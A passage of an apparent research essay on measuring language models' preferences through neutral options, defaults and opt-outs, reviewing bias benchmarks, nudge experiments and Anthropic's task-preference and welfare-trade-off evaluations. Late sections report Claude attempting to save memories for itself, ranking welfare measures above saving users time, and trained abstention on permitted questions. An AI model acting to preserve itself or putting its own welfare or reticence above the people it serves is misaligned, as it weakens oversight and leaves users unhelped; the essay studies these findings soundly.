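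They measured bias by the *parity gap*, the share of choices for one side minus the share for the other, leaving out neutral answers. A gap of 60% means an 80:20 split. They conclude that the neutral option had little effect and rarely moved the gap by more than five percentage points.

Their detailed results for gender don't fit that summary. The gap moved by at least five points in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and test, mostly where models abstained often:

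| Test | What the model chooses | Abstention rate, lowest to highest model | Models whose gap moved by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | The odder of two sentences | 0.4% to 19.6% | 1 of 10 |
| RedditBias | The odder of two sentences | 0.5% to 43.6% | 4 of 10 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | Who is likelier to have written a toxic sentence | 0% to 84.0% | 3 of 10 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | Who should receive a benefit | 38.4% to 98.0% | 6 of 10 |
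| BBQ | Who fits a description, without evidence | 80.5% to 99.7% | 9 of 10 |

Models seldom used the neutral option on StereoSet, so it could hardly have changed much there. On BBQ and DiscrimEvalGen, the scoring makes the option's effect harder to judge. If all 25 answers to a prompt were neutral, the researchers recorded an even split, which pulls the average gap towards zero. On BBQ, gpt-oss-120b abstained 98% of the time. At that rate, all 25 answers should be neutral for at least 60% of prompts, which would cut its forced-choice gap of 23% to about 9% even if its remaining choices hadn't changed. The reported gap was 10.6%.

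For that model, the original bias may therefore have been just as strong in the few answers that named someone. This supports the researchers' point that models keep their leanings when they can abstain, even though the reported gap fell by more than half. The scoring rule can't explain every change, because it only shrinks gaps, and Llama 4's gap on DiscrimEvalGen grew from 21.6% to 35.0% with the neutral option.

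These results are compatible with the collapse that Mahajan and colleagues found. A parity gap is one average, so a few dozen answers can show its direction if the gap is large. A ranking of 16 values needs enough answers to separate each value from its neighbours, so it becomes unreliable much sooner as neutral answers increase. Marcuzzi and colleagues also sampled each prompt many times, which picks up rare answers that a single response at temperature zero would miss. In three of their five tests, most models seldom abstained. Neutral answers cause the most problems when models give them often and the researcher needs a fine-grained result.

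### Questions with a right answer

If a question has a right answer, a researcher can check whether a model uses a neutral option too often or too rarely. Hosseini and colleagues tested four models this way, using questions about an imaginary person's preferences. The prompt listed 150 comparisons between 100 items, and the model had to infer whether the person preferred one item to another. The answer sometimes followed from a chain of comparisons, but in other cases the list didn't determine it.

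Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recognised the unanswerable questions when it had no neutral option. When the researchers offered a choice of answers that included "not enough information", it got all of them right, but its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 100% to 33% because it chose the neutral answer for those as well. With the same option added, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 100% on the unanswerable questions and stayed at 100% on the others.

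The models made the opposite error with "none of the above", choosing it too rarely. In a second task, they had to pick an allocation of houses or partners that met a strict standard of stability (roughly, that nobody could do better by swapping). When no allocation on the list met the standard, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%, gpt-oss-120b 56% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%. No model chose it when a correct allocation was on the list.

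The models may have under-used the neutral options in this task because they believed they had found a correct answer, not because they were reluctant to abstain. Checking an allocation is hard, and they often picked one that met a weaker version of the standard. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5 overused one neutral option and almost never used the other, which is hard to explain by a general tendency to abstain. All four models are now out of date, but the method is still useful. A researcher who offers "equal" in a study of preferences could include a few pairs where one option is plainly better, such as sorting 40 words or 4,000 for a model that dislikes sorting. Frequent "equal" answers on those pairs would show that the model isn't using "equal" to report a tie.

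### When the chooser is indifferent by design

Researchers don't know in advance whether a model is indifferent between two tasks, but they can tell it to play a user who is indifferent. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described a user who either liked or disliked risk and asked which of two phone cases the user would choose, vivid tangerine or muted pewter. Some prompts added that the user had no colour preference.

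If two users are indifferent between colours and differ only in their attitude to risk, their choices shouldn't differ, even if they don't pick each colour half the time. In five models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, the choices often did differ. The researchers counted a shift when the probability of a choice moved by more than 15 percentage points, and found one in 37.7% to 76.3% of 477 test cases, depending on the model. When the prompt gave the user a definite taste in colour, the figure was at most 3.6%.

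The models had understood the instruction. In 515 of 800 tests on a separate set of questions, a model reported the user's neutrality correctly at least 90% of the time, but its choices still shifted. The shifts also weren't random, since choices that shifted both with and without the statement of neutrality moved in the same direction in 1,237 of 1,240 cases. Adding an explicit answer for indifference didn't solve the problem. Either the shifts remained large or, in OLMo 2 32B, risk attitude lost most of its effect on the questions where it should have mattered.

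This evidence is about role-play, not the models' own preferences, but it is relevant to Mazeika's defence of forced choice. The instructions said these users were indifferent, and the models broke the tie by associating risk with bright colours. Averaging over the order of the options doesn't remove such an association, so a forced choice would record it as a preference for tangerine.

Models' answers can also describe a choice as random when it isn't. For answers that did so, Marcuzzi and colleagues checked whether the model picked the same side after the options swapped places. Random choices would match half the time, but gpt-oss-120b's choices matched 81.8% of the time on StereoSet. Instructing the models to answer randomly, however, reduced gpt-oss-120b's parity gap from 65.2% to 2.8%, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell only from 61.0% to 58.8%.

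### What a neutral answer reports

The simplest explanation of a neutral answer is that the model values both options about equally. If so, neutral answers should become rarer as forced choices become more lopsided. The rise in correlation for Llama 3.1 405B fits this explanation, because it suggests that the pairs the model abstained on contained little information about its values.

The bias tests fit it poorly. When Llama 3.1 70B had to decide who should receive a benefit, it chose the woman about 89% of the time. When it could decline, it did so in 91.9% of its answers. The same model also showed a strong lean on StereoSet, about 80:20, but abstained only 2.2% of the time. Near-ties can't easily explain why it abstained so much more often on the test where its average lean was stronger. (An average can hide how close the individual questions were, so data for each question would make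 a better test.)

Training is a more natural explanation of that contrast. Developers teach chatbots to avoid decisions like choosing between a man and a woman for a benefit, while judging which sentence is odder looks harmless. Marcuzzi and colleagues suggest that frequent neutral answers may come from defensive training, and they found no reliable relation between how often a model abstained and how biased its other choices were. If training is the cause, abstaining should depend on the topic and persist after small improvements to the options. It should also be much weaker for choices such as metaphors against sorting, which developers have little reason to make a model avoid. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since none of these experiments varied the training.

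Sen's point that a menu can carry information applies here too, since a model that sees "it depends" on the list may infer that the question is hard and that this is the expected answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's loss of accuracy on answerable questions looks like an example. The effect isn't general, because no model chose "none of the above" when that answer was wrong. To measure it, a researcher could vary how the neutral option is introduced, for example by adding that few of the questions call for it. That remark should change answers the model inferred from the menu but not answers that reflect indifference.

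For moral and social questions, trained reticence seems the best supported of these explanations, and indifference the weakest as a general account. For ordinary tasks, these experiments don't settle which explanation is right. The breast cancer study's design could help, because it asked people who had declined both treatments to choose one anyway. If a model answers "equal" but picks the metaphors 90% of the time in both orders when made to choose, either its neutral answer hid a preference or it has a consistent way of breaking ties. Making the sorting task slightly shorter would help to tell which, since a model that was only breaking a tie should switch to sorting, while one that strongly prefers metaphors should not.

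## Experiments that mark one option as the default

Marking one option as the default leaves the set of options unchanged, unlike adding a neutral answer. A stable preference should therefore stay the same if switching has no downside and the default doesn't imply a recommendation. People's choices often shift anyway, and only some of the usual explanations could apply to a language model.

### Organ donors and other human precedents

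In 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. Those given a default could change it with one click. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to donate, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default. Most of the effect therefore came from people who stayed non-donors when that was the default.

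Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. At least 86% of people counted as donors in countries that presume consent, and at most 28% did in countries that require people to register. This comparison is weak evidence about preferences, because it counts everyone who never thought about the question as having accepted the default. The figures also don't translate directly into transplants. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) describes presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health services that recover and transplant organs.

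Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the organ donation experiment with 1,920 people in the United States and again found a default effect. They found no default effect when they asked whether people wanted to hear about future health surveys, although an earlier experiment had found one. The wording of that question did affect the answers, as more people agreed to "notify me" than declined "do not notify me".

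Default effects in people are large on average but vary widely. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results from almost 74,000 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in yes-or-no choices. The effect was positive in 46 of the 58 results, too small to distinguish from zero in ten, and negative in two. These studies compare one default with its opposite, which usually produces a larger difference than comparing a default with no default.

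### Which explanations could apply to a model

Psychologists usually explain default effects in three ways. Switching takes effort, so people may not bother. A default can also look like an endorsement from whoever set it. Or people may use the default as a reference point, treating it as something they already have, and losing something tends to matter more to people than gaining it. Jachimowicz and colleagues found stronger effects when people saw the default as advice or as the status quo.

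Effort is the hardest explanation for default effects to apply to models, because a short answer takes about the same computation whichever option the model picks. The exception is an agent that works through several steps, since it can finish sooner by leaving the default in place.

The idea that a default implies endorsement applies much more easily to chatbots, because developers train them to work out what a user wants from limited hints. It is more doubtful that a model treats the default as a reference point, because it has nothing to lose by giving up a default in a one-off question, though it could reproduce a human habit it learned from text. A model might also repeat a number or label because the prompt just mentioned it, whether or not the prompt calls it a default.

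### The game of baskets and prizes

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight models a game that other researchers had tested on people. The player chooses one basket from either two or five, each holding either two or five kinds of prize. The player can see what each kind of prize is worth, and these values always add up to 30 points, but the number of each prize in a basket is hidden. These counts run from 0 to 10 and average 5, and the player loses 2 points for each one revealed. A basket with five prizes worth 23 points each and four worth 7 each is worth 143 points, so a player who revealed three counts before choosing it would score 137.

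In half of the games, the player first gets an offer to take one particular basket. Anyone who declines plays on as usual. The offered basket is always the one with the most prizes in total, whatever they are worth. The instructions call it "recommended" and explain that it pays the most when all prizes are equally valuable. In the control games, the same rule identifies a basket, but the player is not told which one. The share of players who end up with it anyway is the baseline.

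This is closer to advice given before the game starts than to a strict default, because a model has to respond to the offer either way.

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) extended the experiment to fourteen models. Each model played 340 games with only the instructions, 340 with a prompt to reason step by step, and 340 with added examples of games that people had played. Without the offer, people chose the basket 51% of the time, and most models came close to that. With the offer, people chose it 88% of the time, while GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini chose it every time. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 34% without the offer to 99% with it. The rates for GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models did not differ significantly from people's. The other models still chose the basket more often than people did when prompted to reason step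 by step or given human examples.

### Was accepting the basket a mistake?

Accepting the offer was often a good decision. A player who chooses at random earns 150 points on average. People earned 161 in the control games and 175 with the offer. The models that always accepted the offer earned almost 180, while the best model without it, GPT-5, earned 167. A high acceptance rate is therefore not by itself evidence of a mistake.

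Cherep and colleagues split the games by whether the offered basket was the best one, to separate sensible from excessive acceptance. Most models accepted it at high rates in both cases. But players get the offer before they have revealed anything, so they can't tell whether the basket is the best. People didn't accept it more often when it was the best one either.

Players can see how unequal the prize values are. The offered basket's extra prizes are as likely to have low values as high ones, so its average payoff is the same for any set of values. But searching earns much more when one prize is worth 28 of the 30 points, because the player only needs to check that prize in each basket. A sensible player should therefore decline the offered basket more often in such games. Comparing acceptance rates between games with equal and unequal prizes would be a better test of whether a model follows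 the default for a good reason.

A different nudge in the same study gives clearer evidence that models follow nudges too often. The game suggests a basket picked at random and reveals its largest count for free. People took such a suggestion 35% of the time when it came at the start. GPT-5 took it 64% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting, and in the 2025 study Claude 3 Haiku took it 99% of the time. The free count sometimes makes the suggested basket attractive, but far less often than these models took it.

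More reasoning made models less likely to choose the default. Cherep and colleagues found that GPT-5 chose the default basket 99% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting. At medium settings, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all chose it less often than people did. For GPT-5, the medium setting cost about 100 times as much to run as the lowest. It isn't clear that the extra spending would get users better decisions in this game, since accepting every offer already earned more than people did.

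### Changing the sentence that presents the default

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested defaults that, unlike the offered basket, came without a reason to accept them. Seven models played two games with three imaginary partners, each time choosing a number from 0 to 30. In the extraction game, the number is how many tokens to take from a shared resource, and each token yields less as the group takes more. In the contribution game, it is how much to pay towards a group target of 60, and everyone loses most of their money if the group falls short. The models were told to make the choice they most preferred, without reasoning first.

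The prompt then gave a pre-filled choice, such as an extraction of 26, followed by one of four sentences. The researchers read the models' probabilities and calculated how much the default $d$ added to the probability of its own value:

$$\text{net pull} = P(d \mid \text{default } d) - P(d \mid \text{no default})$$

| Sentence after the pre-filled number, abridged | Extraction game | Contribution game |
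|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected for you, but you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pre-filled; keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default; select whatever you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests it; choose your preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Effort can't explain these results. The permissive third sentence had the weakest pull toward the default in both games. The researchers treat "the system suggests" as the most directive wording and report that it strengthened the default. That holds only in the extraction game, and even there a sentence that mentioned no source for the number did just as well. All four sentences let the model change the number, so permission alone can't explain why the third had the weakest pull.

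In the researchers' own figures, the default's average pull varied more across models than across the four wordings, which doesn't support their conclusion that wording matters more than which model is answering. Across wordings, the pull varied by 0.29 in the extraction game and 0.28 in the contribution game. Across models, it varied by 0.45 in the extraction game (from 0.32 to 0.77) and by 0.63 in the contribution game (from 0 to 0.63). Gemma 4 31B ignored the default in the contribution game under every wording.

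Replacing a single sentence can greatly change the same model's answers. In the contribution game, Llama 3.3 70B had a pull of 0.97 with the first sentence and 0 with the third. In the extraction game, Qwen3.5 9B had a pull of 0 with the third sentence and 0.90 with the fourth. A test that uses only one wording is therefore weak evidence of how readily a model follows defaults in general.

Defaults also had a larger effect when they differed from the tested number the model preferred (0.58 in the extraction game, against 0.25 when they matched it). Part of this gap arises because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If a model already gives a number a probability of 0.8, a default can add at most 0.2. Measuring the effect in log-odds would avoid this limit.

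The models did not consistently follow defaults more than people had in an earlier version of the extraction game. With a default of 23, people moved 63% of the way from their usual average to the default, and the models moved 59%. With a default of 11, people moved 44% of the way, and the models went slightly past the default.

### Preselected products in an online shop

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested defaults with agents that operate a web browser in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. Six models shopped for a user who was planning a meal with friends, choosing between two products in each of six categories. In one condition, the shop had already selected a product in every category. Each product was the default for half of the agents, so if defaults had no effect, agents would choose the default product 50% of the time.

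The agents kept the default in 92% of choices with reasoning switched off and 86% with reasoning set to high. Most of that drop came from the larger models. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 84% to 48%, which leaves no sign of a default effect. When the shop instead labelled a product as having the highest customer satisfaction, agents chose it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it, so reasoning did not make them harder to influence in general. Reasoning may have helped them discount the default because a preselected box, unlike the label, gives no reason to prefer a product.

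The 50% baseline doesn't measure how strong the agents' preferences were. An agent that always buys the same brand of pasta would match the default half the time, and so would an agent that picks at random. The results therefore don't show whether the defaults overrode clear preferences or mostly decided choices between products the agents liked about equally. It would help to compare the results for each pair of products with the choices agents made when nothing was preselected.

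Two other explanations are more plausible here than in the number games. An agent may leave a preselected product in place partly because doing so saves a click. An agent shopping for someone else might also assume the user had already chosen that product. The prompt asked each agent to select its own preferred products, but a cautious assistant could still hesitate to undo a user's choice.

### Doing nothing as an unmarked default

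Some questions have an unmarked default. In a dilemma about whether to intervene, the default is doing nothing. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from failing to act. For example, someone with this bias might refuse a vaccine that kills one child in 10,000 even though the disease it prevents would kill two in 10,000.

In 2025, the psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several chatbots' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. Where a moral rule conflicted with the better overall outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". When the researchers reworded a question so that "no" meant acting, the models' advice could flip, but people's answers generally did not. Both biases also appeared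 in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The researchers then compared models with and without further training as chatbots, and the results suggested that this training was the likely cause.

The correction for position bias can also separate a bias towards "no" from a preference for inaction. Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time when asked whether a nurse should report a colleague, and 60% of the time when asked whether the nurse should stay silent. In log-odds, the bias towards "no" is then 0.90 and the preference for staying silent is 0.49. After the correction, the model favours silence about 62% of the time, compared with 80% based on the first question alone.

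Even the corrected figure may not reflect omission bias, since the model may have a good reason to protect the colleague. To isolate the bias, the researcher needs a second dilemma in which protecting the colleague requires acting, for example one where a report goes out automatically unless the nurse cancels it.

The bias towards "no" can also be mistaken for a default effect. If a prompt assigns the sorting task and asks "Would you like to switch to the metaphors?", a model that tends to say "no" will keep sorting. If the prompt asks "Would you like to keep the sorting task?", the same tendency will look like a preference for switching. Experimenters can avoid this problem by having the model name a task instead of answering yes or no.

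### A weak preference, a hint or an order

The same correction measures a default effect if each task is the default in turn. Suppose a model picks the metaphors 95% of the time when they are the default and 50% of the time when sorting is the default. If both defaults shift the choice equally in log-odds, the preference and the default effect are both 1.47. Without a default, the model should pick the metaphors about 81% of the time. The interpretation of the default effect depends on how it responds to further changes.

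If the model only uses the default to break ties, a small improvement to the other task should make it switch. Consistent with this, Montero-Porras and colleagues found that defaults had less pull when the models could choose only 0, 15 or 30 than when they could choose any whole number up to 30, where neighbouring numbers are nearly equivalent. But weak preferences can't explain why the default's pull on Llama 3.3 fell from 0.97 to 0, because only the sentence changed, while the numbers and payoffs stayed the same.

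If the model takes the default as a hint about what the user wants, telling it that a coin toss chose the default should remove the effect. The model could easily take the default as a hint in the basket game, because the instructions recommend the basket and give a reason. None of the experiments on marked defaults included a coin toss, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from such hints outside the basket game. If the effect remained after a coin toss, the model might be using the default as a reference point or just repeating a number from the prompt. Mentioning the same number in the prompt without making it the default would test for repetition.

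A model that treats the default as an order should keep it even when the alternative is plainly better. For example, it would sort 4,000 words rather than switch to 40, even though it prefers short lists. A plainly worse default is a more useful test than telling the model that the user is happy with either task, which should cancel an order but would also weaken a hint about the user's wishes. The closest existing case is the extraction game's default of 26 tokens, which none of the game's strategic benchmarks recommends. Under all four wordings, GPT-5.1 gave this default a probability of at least 0.92, while Llama 3.3 almost never chose it. Treating defaults as orders could explain GPT-5.1's answers but not Llama 3.3's.

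A prompt without a default is better for measuring preferences between tasks. Averaging over both defaults works when the default effect is moderate but becomes impractical when the model nearly always stays with the task it is given. If it keeps the metaphors in 99% of the trials where they are the default, and the sorting in 98% of the trials where that is the default, the estimated preference for the metaphors is 59%. That estimate depends entirely on the difference between one switch and two in every hundred trials.

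## Task choices with an opt-out as the zero point

A prompt that offers two tasks and no default can measure which one a model prefers, but not whether it would do either of them if it could decline both. The problem lies in the scores themselves. In the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same number $c$ to every score changes no prediction:

$$\frac{e^{\theta_i + c}}{e^{\theta_i + c} + e^{\theta_j + c}} = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

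Forced choices between tasks determine the distances between scores but not where zero lies. Researchers often put zero at the average task, so a positive score means only that the model favours the task over a typical one on the list.

Adding an opt-out such as "do nothing" gives the preference scale a meaningful zero point. Suppose a model picks the metaphors over the sorting 75% of the time, a gap of 1.10 in log-odds. If the opt-out scores 0.5 below the sorting, the model would choose sorting over doing nothing 62% of the time. If the opt-out scores 0.5 above the sorting, that falls to 38%, though the model would still usually choose the metaphors over doing nothing. If the opt-out scores 0.5 above the metaphors, the model would usually decline both tasks. In all three cases, the model would pick the metaphors 75% of the time if it had to choose one of the two tasks.

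### Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4

The best-known use of this idea is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the report on testing that the company published with the model. Anthropic generated tasks that varied in difficulty, topic, type and expected effect on the world (positive, neutral or negative). It added some "free choice" tasks, such as "Do anything you like", and some opt-outs, such as "Do nothing" and "Discontinue this interaction". Claude saw two items at a time and had to complete the one it preferred. Anthropic calculated Elo ratings over 75 rounds of comparisons and set zero at the mean rating of the opt-outs.

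Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% fell below zero, the opt-out point, compared with 7.9% of the tasks with a positive effect. About 90% of the positive and neutral tasks combined were above zero. Because users seldom make harmful requests, Anthropic concluded that most of Claude's everyday work fits its preferences. Claude also favoured free choice over prescribed tasks and leaned towards easier tasks, but showed no consistent preference for any topic or type of task.

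The percentages depend on the opt-outs' ratings. In an invented example, "do nothing" is rated −100 and "discontinue this interaction" is rated +20, so their mean is −40.

| Task | Average task at zero | "Do nothing" at zero | Mean opt-out at zero | "Discontinue" at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help a tenant | 180 | 280 | 220 | 160 |
| Write four metaphors | 120 | 220 | 160 | 100 |
| Write crossword clues | 60 | 160 | 100 | 40 |
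| Sort 40 words | −20 | 80 | 20 | −40 |
| Sort 80 words | −60 | 40 | −20 | −80 |
| Write a threatening message | −280 | −180 | −240 | −300 |
| Harmless tasks below zero | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Every column gives the same ranking and the same predicted choice between any two tasks. But the share of harmless tasks that fall below the opt-out is 0%, 20% or 40%, depending on which opt-out is used. Real opt-outs could plausibly differ this much, since "discontinue this interaction" may suggest that something has gone wrong, while "do nothing" can read as an odd request to comply with. Anthropic reports only the mean, so how much results vary between its opt-outs is unknown.

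Counting the tasks on each side of zero also hides how close each task is to zero. In the column that uses the mean opt-out, the model would choose the shorter list over a typical opt-out 53% of the time and the longer list 47% of the time, yet the two lists count as opposite results. If each item took part in all 75 rounds, sampling error alone would give its rating a standard error of at least 40 points. Such errors are far too small to explain the contrast between 87.2% and 7.9%, but they could easily move the 7.9% by a few points.

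Developers train Claude to refuse harmful requests and to help with harmless ones, which by itself would put most harmful tasks below the opt-out and most harmless tasks above it. A trained tendency is still a preference in the behavioural sense, but it leaves open whether the model chose "do nothing" over a harmful task because it avoids that work or because "do nothing" was the closest option to a refusal. Harmless tasks are more informative, since refusal training gives a model little reason to turn them down. A list of the positive tasks that made up the 7.9% would therefore reveal more about Claude's dislikes than the much larger figure for harmful tasks.

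The opt-outs were also ordinary items in the pool, not a third answer available in every choice, so a model choosing between two harmful tasks had no option to do neither. If a task was never compared directly with an opt-out, its position relative to zero depends on the ratings of the items it was compared with, and so on the assumption that one scale fits all the choices. The experiments with added portfolios are a reason to check that assumption by offering "do nothing" alongside both tasks.

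### From a zero point to correlations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has no section on task preferences, but Anthropic tested them again in its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, using 3,600 tasks. Of these, 3,170 were based on patterns in real use, such as coding, writing and answering questions. The other 430 covered unusual cases, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model pick its own topic. Models again had to complete the task they preferred. The Elo ratings came from 50 rounds of the Swiss system, a chess tournament format that pairs players with similar results so far.

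Anthropic does not describe any opt-outs in this experiment. It had another language model score every task on seven features, such as difficulty and helpfulness, then calculated how strongly each feature correlated with the ratings. Adding 200 points to every rating would not change the correlations, so the analysis doesn't need a zero point.

Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the best predictors of task preference. Mythos Preview's ratings correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of the three other Claude models compared, whereas Claude Opus 4 had leaned towards easier tasks. Anthropic interprets Mythos Preview's result as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones, because the harder tasks in this set were usually more complex and novel. Mythos Preview was also the only model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more freedom.

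The 2026 tasks would have tested Anthropic's earlier claim about everyday work better than the 2025 tasks, because most of them came from real use. The 2025 tasks were synthetic and weren't meant to match what users ask for. But the 2026 evaluation, unlike the 2025 one, had no zero point, so it can't show what share of its tasks the model would rather do than skip.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Mythos Preview chose to develop an art installation about an animal's senses over designing a cheap water filter, on the grounds that the installation was more captivating, though the filter was more useful. Claude Opus 4 had rated both tasks among its favourites, well above the opt-outs. Mythos Preview might also readily choose the filter over doing nothing, but a choice between the two tasks doesn't show whether it would.

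Anthropic also tested six versions of the prompt. One didn't ask the model to complete its choice, another mentioned that other agents would do whatever it left, and three asked for the most enjoyable, engaging or helpful task. Apart from the "helpful" version, the ratings correlated at 0.73 to 0.89. Having to do the task seems to have made only a moderate difference to the ranking, at least for this model. The helpfulness ranking correlated with the preference ranking at only 0.48, which is evidence that the model didn't simply choose the tasks it judged most useful to users.

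A high rating also doesn't necessarily mean that a task is pleasant. Anthropic measured activity inside four models along directions associated with emotion words. In all four, preference for a task correlated with higher arousal (0.35 to 0.43), but its correlation with positive as opposed to negative emotion ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. Many of the preferred tasks involved hard problems or people in difficult situations. If these measurements reflect anything relevant to welfare, a model may choose a task that engages it without representing the task as a good experience. An opt-out wouldn't settle that, but it would show whether the model takes on such tasks when it could avoid them.

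Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 liked creative and narrative tasks more than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Claude Opus 5 resembled Mythos 5 but especially liked tasks with tight, puzzle-like constraints, according to Anthropic's results as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 5*. One of its favourite tasks was a history of physics in which Newton never wrote the *Principia*. At least 80% of the 50 tasks Opus 5 avoided most were also in the bottom tenth for each of the other models compared.

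All of these findings rank tasks only relative to each other. Some tasks must come at the bottom even if the model would rather do every task on the list than do nothing. This matters for a task that ranks in the bottom third and merely looks dull, but it isn't a serious worry for the lowest-rated tasks, most of which are probably harmful.

### Trading welfare measures against helpfulness

Mythos Preview had suggested changes that Anthropic could make to the model's situation. Anthropic then asked several models to choose between one of these welfare measures and a benefit to users. The benefits ranged from saving one user a few hours to improving many lives. In other scenarios, the models chose between a welfare measure and avoiding harm, starting with refusing to write an insulting message.

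With the standard wording, Mythos Preview chose the welfare measure over saving a user a few hours 83% of the time. Against avoiding a minor harm, it did so only 12% of the time. The first result changed a great deal with the introduction to the question:

| Introduction to the question | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 47% | 40% |
| The question comes from Anthropic's welfare team | 83% | 80% | 45% |
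| Training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare | 91% | 90% | 57% |

(In one passage Anthropic swaps the 83% and 91% for Mythos Preview, but this order agrees with its main result and with the other models.)

Yet when Anthropic asked Mythos Preview the same question 30 times with different phrasings and orders, only 8% of the answers disagreed with the majority. Rewording the question therefore did not reveal how much the answer depended on who seemed to be asking. A model that learns it is talking to a welfare team may reasonably infer that the team wants to hear about its welfare, much as it can take a default as a hint about what a user wants.

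These questions are hypothetical, and the model can't choose to have neither change. An 83% preference for the welfare measure could mean that the model values the measure highly or that it puts little value on saving one user a few hours. Averaged over five models, the rate at which a measure was chosen ranged from 88% for letting models form lasting relationships to 23% for the ability to end interactions. We can rank the measures from these rates, but to find out whether the models want the lowest-ranked ones, we would need to compare each measure with no change.

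A different objection, from Mowshowitz, is that the two sides often differed in scale. A welfare measure could affect every copy of Claude and perhaps benefit future users too, while the alternative inconvenienced one person. A model with no special concern for its own welfare might still pick the measure. For Opus 5, Anthropic tried to match the scale of the two sides and, in one version, told the model to ignore any benefits to users from the welfare measure.

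Opus 5 was the most willing of the models in that comparison to give up some helpfulness for welfare measures, but it almost never accepted harm to a specific person. Anthropic had found that Mythos 5, by contrast, was somewhat more willing than its predecessors to put helpfulness first. Because the scenarios changed, it is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from the models.

Opus 5 also gave very low priority to keeping its memory and to not being retired. Mowshowitz suspects that these answers are distorted, partly because Claude has tried to save memories for itself in other settings. Opus 5 itself suggested 74% of the time in welfare interviews that training might have made its answers positive. Training could instead have changed the preferences themselves, in which case the answers would be accurate. Either way, an opt-out wouldn't help, because the same training could affect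 how often the model chooses it.

### Free replies, forced replies and sequences of tasks

In March 2026, an independent researcher tried a smaller version of the Claude Opus 4 experiment on GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The list had twelve items: the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated tasks that Anthropic had published, plus "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models only had to name their choice, not carry it out. In one condition they replied freely, and a second model worked out which option they had picked. In the other, a fixed output format forced them to name one of the two options.

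With the opt-out's score set to zero, each task was on the same side of zero for both models and in both formats. The size of the scores often differed, in some cases by more than the statistical uncertainty. Switching between free and forced replies therefore changed how strongly a model preferred doing a task or doing nothing, but not which one it preferred.

This agreement on signs is encouraging, but the test was easy. The ten tasks, such as writing a short poem and designing a lethal virus, came from the two extremes of Claude Opus 4's ranking. The test included no tasks near the zero point, where a change of format is most likely to matter.

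A free reply also lets the model opt out of every choice by refusing both options. Both models often did so when they had to choose between two harmful tasks. In one reply, Haiku declined both and described the request as a test of whether it would cooperate. The refusals left fewer choices between disliked tasks, which made those tasks' scores much less certain. Forcing an answer supplies the missing choices, but the model would not otherwise have made them. For a welfare question, the refusal is probably more useful, since it shows directly that the model prefers neither task to doing nothing.

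The researcher then offered sequences of two tasks, using only the forced format. If a sequence's value were the sum of its parts, two tasks with positive scores should beat the opt-out by more than either would alone. Scores for sequences correlated with these sums, but Haiku's choices ranked the opt-out inconsistently, with "do nothing" below many single tasks but above sequences of the same tasks.

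Diminishing returns alone can't explain that. Suppose a poem scores 1 and an art installation scores 0.8, with the opt-out at 0. If the installation added nothing once the poem was done, the sequence would still score 1. For the sequence to fall below zero, adding the installation would have to lower the score by more than 1, even though Haiku would choose the installation on its own over the opt-out.

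Haiku might have a real preference against longer tasks, or the menu might have made the opt-out more attractive because it was the only short option. A test could offer the single poem, the two-task sequence and "do nothing" in the same experiment. If the poem still beat the opt-out but the sequence didn't, length would be the more likely reason. If the poem lost too, the zero point would have moved.

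### Twenty models without an opt-out

Wang and colleagues tested far more models and, like Anthropic, instructed them to do the task they chose. But none of their forced-choice prompts included an opt-out, so their results show how much researchers can learn without a zero point.

The 20 models ranked ten categories of question similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting ranked high, while ethical judgments and product recommendations ranked low. The models agreed less on occupational tasks, where the median correlation was 0.53, but they generally ranked professional and scientific services at the top and property work at the bottom. Nearly every model's favourite category was "leisure" questions, which the researchers wrote by working backwards from what models produce when they can write about anything.

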